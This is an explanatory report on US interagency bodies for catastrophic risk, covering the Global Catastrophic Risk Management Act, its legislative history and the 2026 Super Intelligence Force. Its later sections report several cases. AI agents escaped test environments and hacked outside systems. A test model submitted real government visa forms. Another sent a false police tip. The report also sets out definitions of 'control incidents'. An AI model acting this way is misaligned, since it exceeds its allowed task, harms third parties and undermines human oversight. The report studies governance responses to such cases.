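# Interagency Bodies for Catastrophic Risk: How They Are Designed and How They Fit with National Security and Emergency Preparedness

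## Catastrophic risk and the federal bodies that deal with it

An interagency body is a committee, council, task force or office that brings together officials from several government agencies. Governments set up these bodies for problems that involve many agencies but that no single agency is fully responsible for. Catastrophic risks are the extreme case. A severe pandemic, a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a loss of control over advanced AI would require doctors, soldiers, diplomats and engineers at the same time, and in the United States they work for different departments, under different laws and on separate budgets.

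### The legal definitions

Congress defined global catastrophic and existential risks in December 2022, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". An existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Under these definitions, a nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be existential unless it led to human extinction.

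Congress also gave examples of such threats: nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, abrupt climate change, and deliberate or accidental harm from emerging technologies. It did not mention AI by name. When researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, assessed six such threats, they replaced "emerging technologies" with AI. They found that overall global catastrophic risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade.

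The Act also uses the term "catastrophic incident", which has a much lower threshold. It covers any disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage, evacuations or disruption "in an area", so a very large earthquake would qualify. The difference matters because Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk but plans only for catastrophic incidents. A planner could meet much of the planning duty by preparing for a regional disaster, although the plans must also cover the long-term loss of several layers of critical infrastructure.

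### Assessing, preparing, responding

Assessing a risk means estimating how likely it is and how bad it would be. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security must send Congress a report every ten years, with experts' estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years and a list of possible threats that includes the very unlikely ones. Preparing means writing plans, filling stockpiles and running exercises before the event. The Act requires a new annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan (a standing plan for how agencies work together in a disaster), with a strategy for keeping people supplied with food, water, shelter, health care and other basic needs. Responding means acting once the event has begun. The Act also requires a written strategy for this, describing how the federal government would coordinate its response with state, local and tribal governments, companies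 and relief organizations, and which legal authorities it would use.

Assessment, preparation and response have different requirements. Assessment needs specialists with time to think and some independence from the agencies whose budgets depend on their findings. Preparation needs steady funding, even through years without a catastrophe. Response needs someone with the authority to give orders immediately. A panel of part-time scientists cannot run an evacuation, and crisis staff rarely have time to estimate the probability of a supervolcanic eruption.

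### Why ordinary government struggles

For the assessment alone, the Act requires the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to work with sixteen sets of officials, including the President's national security adviser, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the director of the Geological Survey and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency's water office. The 2022 National Biodefense Strategy spreads its goals over fifteen federal agencies with overlapping authorities, according to War on the Rocks, an online journal of security affairs. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, finds the same mismatch for AI, where agencies keep to their sectors but the risks cut across them.

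Agencies also learn mostly from repetition. Emergency managers get better at handling hurricanes because they come every year. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs wrote in its report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), that catastrophic events "are difficult to foresee". Several of them also have no modern case to study. Officials then have to choose between acting early on thin evidence and waiting for better evidence while the danger grows.

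Agency heads also get little credit for spending heavily to prepare for a disaster that never happens, and if it does happen, a dozen agencies share the blame. Funding tends to follow the last crisis. In 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health programs, saying the COVID-19 pandemic was over. Of that, $8.9 billion was for grants that funded disease monitoring, outbreak detection and laboratory testing, according to *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study of biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense criticized hasty action as well, writing in its *National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) that rushed repairs to one weakness had exposed many others.

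The information these bodies need is often secret, highly technical or both. Intelligence officers may know about a weapons program that they cannot discuss with the health officials who would treat its victims. Companies hold much of the knowledge about AI, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues judge that the government does not know enough about AI developers' safeguards to assess the risk across the industry. The government keeps some information secret too. In August 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced AI models, but it had not published the framework when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

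### The main federal bodies

The National Security Council (NSC), which Congress created in 1947, is the President's forum for national security and foreign policy. The President chairs it, and its members include the Vice President and the secretaries of State and Defense. People also use the name for the White House staff under the national security adviser, who prepare decisions through a hierarchy of committees and then press the departments to carry them out. The staff's influence comes from its closeness to the President. It has no laboratories or stockpiles and cannot regulate companies.

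Congress created DHS in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, by merging a large number of agencies. One of them was the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal help in disasters and manages much of the aid that the President can release under the Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law. States and cities normally lead the response on the ground. FEMA's standing in this field is strong enough that the senators who proposed an interagency committee on catastrophic risk in 2022 specified that nothing in their bill would supersede the FEMA Administrator's authority over civilian emergency management.

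The director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the President on science and takes part in budget and research decisions. Two councils work alongside OSTP. The National Science and Technology Council, made up of government officials, coordinates research across agencies. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts, writes reports. In October 2026 a new White House task force on AI asked PCAST to evaluate AI risk in three areas, including biosecurity, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026).

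Most of the expertise and nearly all of the legal power are lower down, in the departments. HHS contains the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks disease, and the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a vaccine may go on the market. The Department of Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The FBI, within the Department of Justice, investigates terrorism. NASA watches for asteroids, and the Geological Survey, in the Department of the Interior, monitors volcanoes. The Department of Commerce contains the small federal center that tests AI models.

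### Borrowed powers

An interagency committee has only the powers and money of its members unless a law gives it more. Congress grants legal powers to particular officials and agencies, and the Constitution forbids the Treasury to pay out money that Congress has not appropriated. A President who sets up a committee can tell his appointees to attend, share what they know and coordinate their use of existing powers, but he cannot give the committee a power over private companies that neither he nor any of its members already had.

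Designing an interagency program does not give agencies the authority to join it, as a plan for emergency computing shows. During the COVID-19 pandemic, government laboratories, companies and universities pooled their supercomputers for research. In 2021 the National Science and Technology Council published a blueprint for a permanent reserve along the same lines. After an exercise in 2024, the council concluded that agencies needed formal authorities before they could take part and share resources. In 2026 Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found that the reserve was still incomplete.

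The newest case is the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that President Trump announced on October 4, 2026. He put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026) but did not specify its powers (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Under the rule, it can do only what its members could already do. Clayton's office can set priorities for the intelligence agencies but cannot license AI models.

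Titles such as "council" and "task force" reveal little about what a body can do. A better guide is what happens when its members disagree, or when someone ignores them:

- A body that advises, such as PCAST, publishes its view, and the President may disregard it.
- A body that coordinates, such as the National Science and Technology Council, brings agencies to an agreement if it can. A department that refuses can go on refusing until the President or someone acting for him settles the matter.
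- A body that decides can bind people who disagree with it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can impose conditions on a foreign purchase of an American company, because Congress gave it that power.
- A body that operates has its own staff and equipment and can send them out. FEMA is one. Another is the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, a group of Energy Department specialists who deploy to nuclear and radiological incidents.

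Many real bodies mix these functions. The NSC advises the President and its staff coordinates the departments, but the decision remains his.

### An example: a pathogen engineered with AI help

Suppose someone uses an AI model to help alter a virus and then releases it in an American city. Hospital doctors would probably notice first and tell the local health department, which would tell the state and the CDC. DHS also has a detection system, BioWatch, built to give early warning of a deliberate attack, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that it has not kept up with the range of pathogens and methods an attacker could now use. The CDC would naturally lead on human cases, but it is much less clear who would combine the hospital data with signals from farms, wastewater and foreign intelligence. A set of proposals on The Republic of Agora (2026), a site that republishes policy papers,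 includes giving the CDC a mandate to integrate such data across the federal government, which suggests that no agency has a sufficient mandate now.

The FBI, the intelligence agencies and the health agencies would all need the same few samples. The FBI would want them as evidence, the intelligence agencies would look for signs of foreign involvement, and the health agencies would try to work out how to stop the disease. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say these groups compete for scarce material, and that health monitoring data do not meet the chain-of-custody standard (a record of who has handled the evidence) that investigators need. Software can help identify where engineered DNA was made. In a 2020 contest, a machine-learning system named the correct laboratory of origin for 81.9 percent of a set of engineered DNA sequences. But such systems recognize only laboratories in their training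 data, and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens are largely missing from the public collections.

Firmly establishing the source of an outbreak could take years. Investigators needed until 2008 to attribute the anthrax letters of 2001, and it took nearly two decades to trace the 1979 anthrax release at Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, to a laboratory accident. This delay complicates the choice of a lead agency, the department that directs the government's work. According to War on the Rocks, HHS leads on pandemics and the Defense Department handles bioweapon threats, but in the first weeks nobody would know which of the two they were facing.

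Treatment is the best-organized part of the response. Hospitals and states would care for the sick, and HHS would lead the federal effort. HHS keeps finished medical supplies in the Strategic National Stockpile, and its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority pays companies to develop new drugs and vaccines. The government can also use the Defense Production Act to make manufacturers fill its orders before those of other customers. The weak point is supplying enough effective drugs and vaccines. The stockpile may hold nothing that works against a new virus, and although scientists designed the first COVID-19 vaccine candidates in days, mass production took much longer.

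No federal agency is clearly in charge of AI developers. The testing center at Commerce, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year and had no permanent head in November 2026, according to ABC News in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its chain of command was also uncertain. The same article describes a recent request that the center's officials report informally to a White House office. The Commerce Secretary had also invited the OSTP director and the National Cyber Director to manage the center with him, according to Reuters in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that required developers to report their tests for biological weapons capability. President Trump revoked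 the order in 2025.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A month later, Senator Maria Cantwell published principles for a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Until Congress passes legislation on this, the developer would probably be the first to decide whether to withdraw its model, subject to whatever a court or state could order.

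Several people would have reason to brief the President. The Director of National Intelligence would report on who might be responsible, the HHS Secretary on the number of cases, and the OSTP director on the science. Congress also created a White House pandemic office in 2022 with its own advisory role. The national security adviser would normally combine these accounts, but there is no agreed point at which the process begins. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call for set procedures to carry unusual biological signals from abroad to national security officials quickly. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi argues that the government should set clear triggers for action before a crisis. Without them, the timing of the first briefing would depend on when some official decided that a cluster of unusual cases was worth the President's attention.

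## Founding a committee by statute: the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act began as a bill to create an interagency committee. Senators Rob Portman (R-Ohio) and Gary Peters (D-Michigan) introduced it as S. 4488 in June 2022. That December, Congress enacted much of the bill in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law, but left out the committee. Instead, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA Administrator must "coordinate an assessment" with officials whom other agencies designate.

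Supporters of the bill wanted one group to look at all the risks together. Brad Carson, a former Army under secretary, and Mike Rogers, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, argued in the online magazine Breaking Defense that the agencies working on separate dangers had different priorities, resources and degrees of urgency. Nobody had ever assessed these risks together for the whole government, and there was no joint plan for them.

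### The committee the senators proposed

The version of S. 4488 that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved in August 2022 gave the President 90 days to set up the interagency committee. The bill's eighteen-line list of members included the national security adviser, the OSTP director, the Director of National Intelligence, the heads of most major departments and the Chair of the Federal Reserve, each of whom would send senior representatives. The President could add anyone else he thought appropriate.

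A senior representative of the President and FEMA's Deputy Administrator for Resilience would co-chair the committee. The pairing made sense because each chair had something the other lacked. FEMA has planners who work on disasters all year, but a FEMA deputy has little hope of getting the Treasury or the Pentagon to answer a request on time, while someone who speaks for the President can.

The Act made the President responsible for most of the committee's products. With the committee's support, the President had to send Congress an assessment of global catastrophic risk within a year and every ten years after that. The President also had to report on whether the government could keep operating during such a catastrophe, write a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs, and recommend further action to Congress. DHS had to run an exercise to test the strategy.

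The bill had much less detail on how the committee would work. It provided no staff, budget, meeting schedule or way of settling disagreements. In an amendment that October, Peters and Portman proposed a second body, a DHS Economic Security Council of officials from within the department, which had to meet at least once a quarter and brief Congress every 180 days for four years (Congressional Record, 2022). Without similar requirements, the catastrophic risk committee could easily have been inactive between assessments.

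### From the bill to the law

The law turned the bill's proposed committee members into a list of officials for DHS and FEMA to coordinate with. It added the Secretary of Transportation and dropped the Director of National Intelligence, the director of the National Intelligence Council and the Chair of the Federal Reserve. Omitting the intelligence officials is hard to understand, since intelligence agencies try to discover the plans of people who could start a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The law also left out the bill's review of how well intelligence collection and early warning systems work for particular threats. DHS and FEMA may bring in intelligence officials under a clause for "other stakeholders", but they do not have to.

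The bill would have required the President to form a committee that included all these agencies. The U.S. Code instead requires DHS and FEMA to coordinate with "senior designees" of the other agencies, but it does not require those agencies to designate anyone or to answer questions.

The Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA Administrator run the process together, with no chair named in the law, and the Secretary submits the report. A cabinet secretary cannot give orders to other cabinet secretaries, and according to the U.S. Code, the Secretary gets no new authority "except to coordinate and facilitate" the assessments and reports. If the Energy Department declined to share an estimate of nuclear risk, the Secretary could take the matter to the White House, as any secretary could without the Act.

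The law kept the assessment but shortened its forecast of whether risk will rise or fall from thirty years to ten. It also loosened the definition of a threat, which in the bill had to be capable of seriously harming civilization at the global scale or causing human extinction. Under the law, a threat qualifies if it could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", so a cyberattack that disabled the national power grid might count.

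The bill would also have required the President to consult outside experts on global catastrophic risk, including academics and people from companies and nonprofits. The law instead requires DHS to consult experts on individual hazards, such as pandemics and supervolcanoes, and does not specify where they should work. That wording could favor people who know one hazard well over people who compare hazards, although comparison is the main purpose of the assessment.

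The law left out the continuity report entirely. Continuity plans are arrangements to keep the government running after an attack or disaster, such as protected bunkers and emergency communication networks. Within 180 days of the assessment, the President would have had to judge whether these plans could keep essential functions going through a global catastrophe. He would also have had to identify gaps in technology, plan for senior leaders to take a larger part in exercises, and submit a budget proposal. Carson and Rogers called continuity planning the "last line of defense". The report was also the only part of the bill that tied the assessment to a budget decision. Under the law, DHS sends its assessment to four congressional committees, but no official has to change a plan or a budget because of it.

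Congress kept nearly all of the requirement for an annex to the government's disaster plans. The annex must be based on the assumptions that infrastructure has been lost, that state and local governments barely function, and that the military is at war or otherwise unable to help much. DHS already had an annex for catastrophes, the National Response Plan's *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2004), but it was based on milder assumptions. Federal resources would deploy in coordination with the affected state, whereas the new annex has to work even if the state government has collapsed.

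The law is weaker than the bill in two ways. The bill called for a description of actions the President "will take", but the law calls for actions the federal government "should take", which makes them recommendations rather than commitments. The law also drops finance from the list of sectors that might fail, though a breakdown in payments would soon interrupt deliveries of food and fuel.

FEMA benefited from the remaining clauses. Its Administrator leads the exercise, which the bill had assigned to DHS as a whole. The Secretary, instead of the President, now makes the recommendations to Congress, but must coordinate with the Administrator on them. The clause protecting the Administrator's authority over civilian emergency management is almost unchanged.

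### When the committee disappeared

None of the people involved appears to have explained publicly why the committee was dropped, but the Congressional Record (2022) shows when it happened. On September 28, 2022, Portman filed the bill as an amendment to the defense bill, with the committee and both chairs intact. On October 11, Senator Jack Reed filed a longer package on behalf of Peters and Portman. It omitted the committee, the chairs and the continuity report, and had the Secretary of Homeland Security conduct the assessment after consulting other agencies. The sponsors had therefore accepted the change at least two months before Congress passed the law. The final negotiators made smaller changes, such as giving FEMA a joint role in the assessment and removing the Federal Reserve.

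The official explanation of the final defense bill, the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Material Statement Submitted by Mr. Smith of Washington* (2022), covers the Act and dozens of other homeland security sections together in three sentences. It states that negotiators took the House provision "with modifying amendments" but gives no reasons.

Some accounts did not reflect the change. On December 8, *Sen. Rob Portman Details Homeland Security Provisions in FY23 NDAA* (Cooper, 2022) still reported that the defense bill would establish an interagency committee. Five days later, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs published its report on S. 4488, which describes the interagency committee in detail. The report accompanied the text that senators had approved in August, and the bill's sponsors had given up that design by December.

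One possible explanation is that a body spanning many departments falls under the jurisdiction of many congressional committees, each of which can delay a bill. The House companion, H.R. 8574, went to the Transportation and Foreign Affairs committees in July 2022 and got no further than a subcommittee. But a duty that falls on DHS alone is easy to include in a package of homeland security measures.

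The White House may also have objected to Congress organizing White House staff. The October package is weak evidence for this, or at least for some difficulty with a body above the departments. Peters and Portman were still willing to create councils, since they proposed the Economic Security Council in the same text, but that council sat entirely inside DHS.

Other senators may have disliked the idea of another committee, though this explanation, like the other two, is a guess. The Federation of American Scientists, which supported the bill, expected critics to call it "unnecessary bureaucracy" and answered in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* that the stakes were too high to take chances. It compared the $16 trillion that COVID-19 had cost the United States with the $65 billion that the White House wanted for preventing the next pandemic. Those figures are a reason to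 spend money on preparation, but not evidence that a committee would spend it well or notice a danger sooner.

### Deadlines and delays

| Duty in the Act | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment | December 23, 2023 | Published in October 2024, about ten months late |
| Next assessment | December 2033 | Not yet due |
| Annex to each interagency plan | None | No public sign of it |
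| Exercise to test the annex strategy | One year after the annex | No date until the annex exists |
| Recommendations to Congress | None | No date to miss |
| Report on the strategy and exercise | One year after the exercise | No date until the exercise takes place |

Only one of these duties has reached a fixed deadline, and DHS appears to have missed it. According to the political scientist Roger Pielke in *Global Existential Risks*, the department's science directorate and FEMA asked a research center that RAND runs for DHS to support the assessment. RAND announced the result in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, on October 31, 2024. The deadline was for submission to Congress, so DHS could have sent the committees a version earlier, but there is no public sign that it did.

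The missing deadline for the annex has a larger effect, because the exercise and the final report never fall due if DHS never writes the annex. This flaw predates the decision to drop the committee, but it was not in the version that Portman and Peters introduced in June 2022. That version gave the President one year to produce the strategy and another 90 days to produce a plan for carrying it out. DHS then had a year to hold the exercise. If Congress had enacted that version on the same day as the final law, the last report would have been due by March 2026.

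The August version moved the strategy into an annex to existing plans and dropped both the one-year limit and the separate plan for carrying out the strategy. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs noted in its report that the new text drew on technical help from agencies and changed the reporting and exercise requirements, but it did not explain why the one-year limit was removed.

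DHS may have written the annex without publishing it. FEMA already withholds some of the government's interagency plans because they contain sensitive information. The August bill required the President to publish the strategy, apart from any restricted section, and required the assessment to be unclassified. The final law has neither requirement, although the first assessment was published anyway. It is reasonable to keep some details of a disaster plan secret, but without a date or a duty to publish, people outside government cannot tell whether the annex is restricted or has not been written.

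Congress does not appear to have amended the Act since 2022. The September 2026 release of the U.S. Code still contains the original duties, and there is no known bill to amend them or revive the committee.

### What a statute can and cannot provide

The main advantage of a statute is permanence, since only Congress can repeal it, while a President can abolish a body created by executive order. DHS received its duties under President Biden and still has them under President Trump. This permanence suits catastrophic risk because a catastrophe may be decades away and each new administration has other priorities.

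Permanence also has a drawback, because a law is slow to adapt. DHS must still coordinate with the head of the U.S. Agency for International Development, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration largely dismantled in 2025. If the list of officials were in an executive order, a President could correct it in a day. Passing a law also gives many people a chance to change it. S. 4488 took six months to become law, which is quick for Congress, and lost its main feature before it passed.

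A second advantage of a statute is that outsiders can check whether agencies have met its requirements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, did this for another DHS duty, a broad review of homeland security strategy that the law requires every four years. DHS released its 2023 review nearly a decade after the previous one, according to Security Magazine's *DHS outlines national security challenges*. GAO's *Quadrennial Homeland Security Review* (2025) found that the department had not fully met 10 of 21 legal requirements for the review and its report.

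That case supports both sides. Congress set a clear deadline, and DHS missed it by years, but the auditors could count the failures only because Congress had put the requirements in statute. If a President had asked for the same review in a memorandum, a later President could have withdrawn it, leaving the auditors with nothing to measure. The catastrophic risk assessment is due only once a decade, so an audit like this would find problems long after anyone could correct them.

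The Act gives the committee little claim to funding. Congress usually funds a program in two steps, first authorizing the spending in one law and then providing the money in another. The Act does neither. On the day Portman filed the committee text in September 2022, he also filed an amendment to help communities prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The Congressional Record shows that this amendment authorized $20 million a year for two years, while the committee text included no figure. When DHS requests a budget, it can cite its legal duty under the Act, but not an amount that Congress authorized.

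The Act also did not create an office to do the work. In *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, examined how DHS handles new risks and found no office there responsible for assessing risk across all of homeland security. An official told the OECD that leaders may be reluctant to take on new duties without new resources, because they could be blamed for failure. In 2022, Congress gave DHS new duties without new resources.

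Hiring outside researchers solves part of the problem, because RAND has specialists that DHS lacks and is more independent of the agencies. But officials from a dozen departments don't learn to work together from an outside report, and the report may be slow to arrive. An official told the OECD that an earlier DHS pilot with RAND took three to four years to produce ten papers on emerging risks. A standing committee might have kept the officials in contact between assessments, but only with the staff and meetings that S. 4488 left out.

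### The President's own advisers

The most serious objection to a statutory committee is that a President has to be free to decide whom he consults, in what setting and about what. The national security adviser, for example, is a member of the President's personal staff and does not need Senate confirmation. If Congress fixes the committee's membership, a President who distrusts the group can send junior officials to its meetings and make his decisions elsewhere. The committee would then take up people's time without influencing those decisions.

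Congress has organized presidential advice for decades. It created the NSC, OSTP and the White House pandemic office. S. 4488 was a mild example of this. The President would have chosen a co-chair and could have added any member, and the national security adviser could have sent a representative. The President could have rejected all of the committee's recommendations, as long as he sent Congress the reports.

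The reply is convincing on the legal question, because a law that requires a report and a list of participants leaves the President free to take advice from anyone. The practical part of the objection is harder to answer, because Congress cannot make a President care about the advice of a committee it creates. This weakness also applies to the law that Congress passed, perhaps more strongly. Designees of the national security adviser and the OSTP director are still on the list, but the Secretary of Homeland Security now requests their help and has less influence over them than the President does.

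Congress could have taken a middle course by keeping the President responsible for the assessment, the annex and their deadlines, but letting him decide which officials would prepare them. He could have used the NSC staff, OSTP, DHS or a new committee, and changed the arrangement if it stopped working. Disputes between departments would have gone to someone with the authority to settle them, and Congress would have known whom to question when a report was late.

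## Founding a task force by presidential decision: the Super Intelligence Force

A President can form a committee of his own officials without Congress. He can do so by executive order, memorandum or simple announcement, and he chooses the members, tasks and end date. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, in a post on his social media site, Truth Social. Its name follows an executive order from the week before, which directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence.

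### From the accord to the charter

Before the announcement, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into several organizations' computers. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Another OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown to allow more time to evaluate new models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.

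The administration sounded stern at first. Trump said the government would watch the industry "closely through the Department of Justice". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told AI companies that the government would not shield them from liability (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised stronger internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight of advanced AI development. The accord also encourages them to meet regularly and set safety standards together. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).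 The accord is voluntary and no court will enforce it, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

The task force followed five days later and adopted a charter at its first official meeting on October 15. The White House does not appear to have published the full text. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) quotes a part that requires the group to plan how to respond to dangers that AI creates for society. The same part tells the group to guard against excessive rules and "regulatory capture", on the grounds that both would hold back new products and rival companies. Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control over its regulators. The aim of preventing it is in tension with the program's invitation to six companies to write their own safety standards.

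An earlier White House measure on AI had a firmer legal form. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, that gave named officials tasks with deadlines. The budget director, for example, had 30 days to find grant money for AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities. According to SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center*, the order also asked developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, would run classified tests to decide which models the early-access program covered. Companies could refuse to take part, but the order was public, so anyone could see which official had missed a deadline.

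The Super Intelligence Force has no known founding document of that kind, only the President's post and a charter its own members adopted. IBTimes UK's *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race* (2026) reported at the launch that officials were still preparing a proposed legal definition, apparently of "super intelligence".

### The leaders and the powers they bring

Jay Clayton, whom the Senate confirmed as Director of National Intelligence in July, chairs the task force. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce. Vance, Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also serve. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

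Each official could contribute something different to this seemingly odd combination. Clayton can direct intelligence agencies to find out how foreign governments use AI, and as a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, he knows how to supervise a partly self-regulating industry. Michael's department is a large customer and can write safety conditions into its contracts. Kupor can help agencies hire people who understand the technology, and the June order had already directed his office to expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists.

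Ferguson's agency, the FTC, has the most direct power over companies. It can sue a business for unfair or deceptive practices, and it has often treated a broken public promise about privacy as deception. A company that signed the accord and then skipped the independent evaluations might face a similar case. That would give the "morally binding" pledge some legal force, but the commission would have to vote to sue and persuade a court that the promise was specific enough for the company to have broken it.

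The task force has 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibilities. According to Gold, the period began when the members adopted the charter, so it ends on February 12, 2027. It is unclear whether the group will continue after that. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the report would also cover how the government handles disclosures of security breaches. The task force would then recommend what agencies could do better under their existing powers, so it does not seem to plan to request new ones.

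At the first meeting, the members divided up the work. The risk report they commissioned from PCAST will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications (those with both civilian and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the accord. Michael agreed to build a system for AI laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that the members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

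Much less is public about coordination with law enforcement. Trump mentioned the Justice Department, but Riley's list of members includes neither the Attorney General nor the FBI director. Prosecutors would also have trouble applying existing law if an AI agent broke into a computer without instructions. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, and Fischer and Presta argue that no party is clearly responsible in such a case. The task force can get investigators and AI specialists to share what they know about the case, but it cannot change what prosecutors have to prove.

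### The visa applications

The task force received its first case before its first official meeting. In early October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department in May and August. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it there. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself had reported the episode to the government.

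The task force's leaders responded by publicly demanding that developers disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. They warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". At the meeting on October 15, they assigned Michael to design the reporting process. The next day, three agencies published guidance on handling such incidents.

The task force acted quickly for a body less than two weeks old. But the word "must" in its statement had no legal force, because no federal law clearly requires companies to report this kind of event. The task force could not fine Anthropic, order it to stop testing or make a rule for future cases. It relied on publicity and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the White House. Anthropic had a particular reason to avoid a quarrel because it was about to offer its shares to the public, but a developer with less to lose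 could have ignored the statement.

The demand could also lead other companies to conclude that it was safer to keep quiet, because officials had threatened the industry in response to a company that came forward voluntarily.

Another of Anthropic's disclosures shows why "immediately" is hard to define. A test model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, nearly all of which had passed before the company knew anything was wrong. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would have done little to shorten that delay. Better monitoring would have helped more, but a reporting protocol can encourage that only indirectly.

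### Defining an incident

The guidance of October 16 came from the NSA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps protect civilian computer networks. NIST is the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. The guidance is voluntary and covers the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. Its main contribution is a pair of definitions, which Hoefer sets out:

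- A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company notices or suffers any harm.
- A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its data is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble. The visa applications seem to count as a control incident, since nobody had hacked the model. If an outsider hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies do not treat this as a control incident in its own right, because an adversary directed the action. Michael's protocol also covers hacks and jailbreaks, so the two systems will overlap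 but not match exactly.

The agencies also ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agent did and find the root cause. Developers should strengthen their controls before they restart the system. The agencies offer channels for reporting incidents and near-misses. Reports of near-misses are useful because near-misses are more common than accidents and can reveal a weak safeguard before it fails completely.

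These definitions are broader than those in state law. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, using essentially the same narrow definition. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far had clearly met that definition. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* cites the Hugging Face attack, which California officials judged to be below their state's threshold. The federal guidance would therefore cover many events that state laws do not, if companies choose to follow it.

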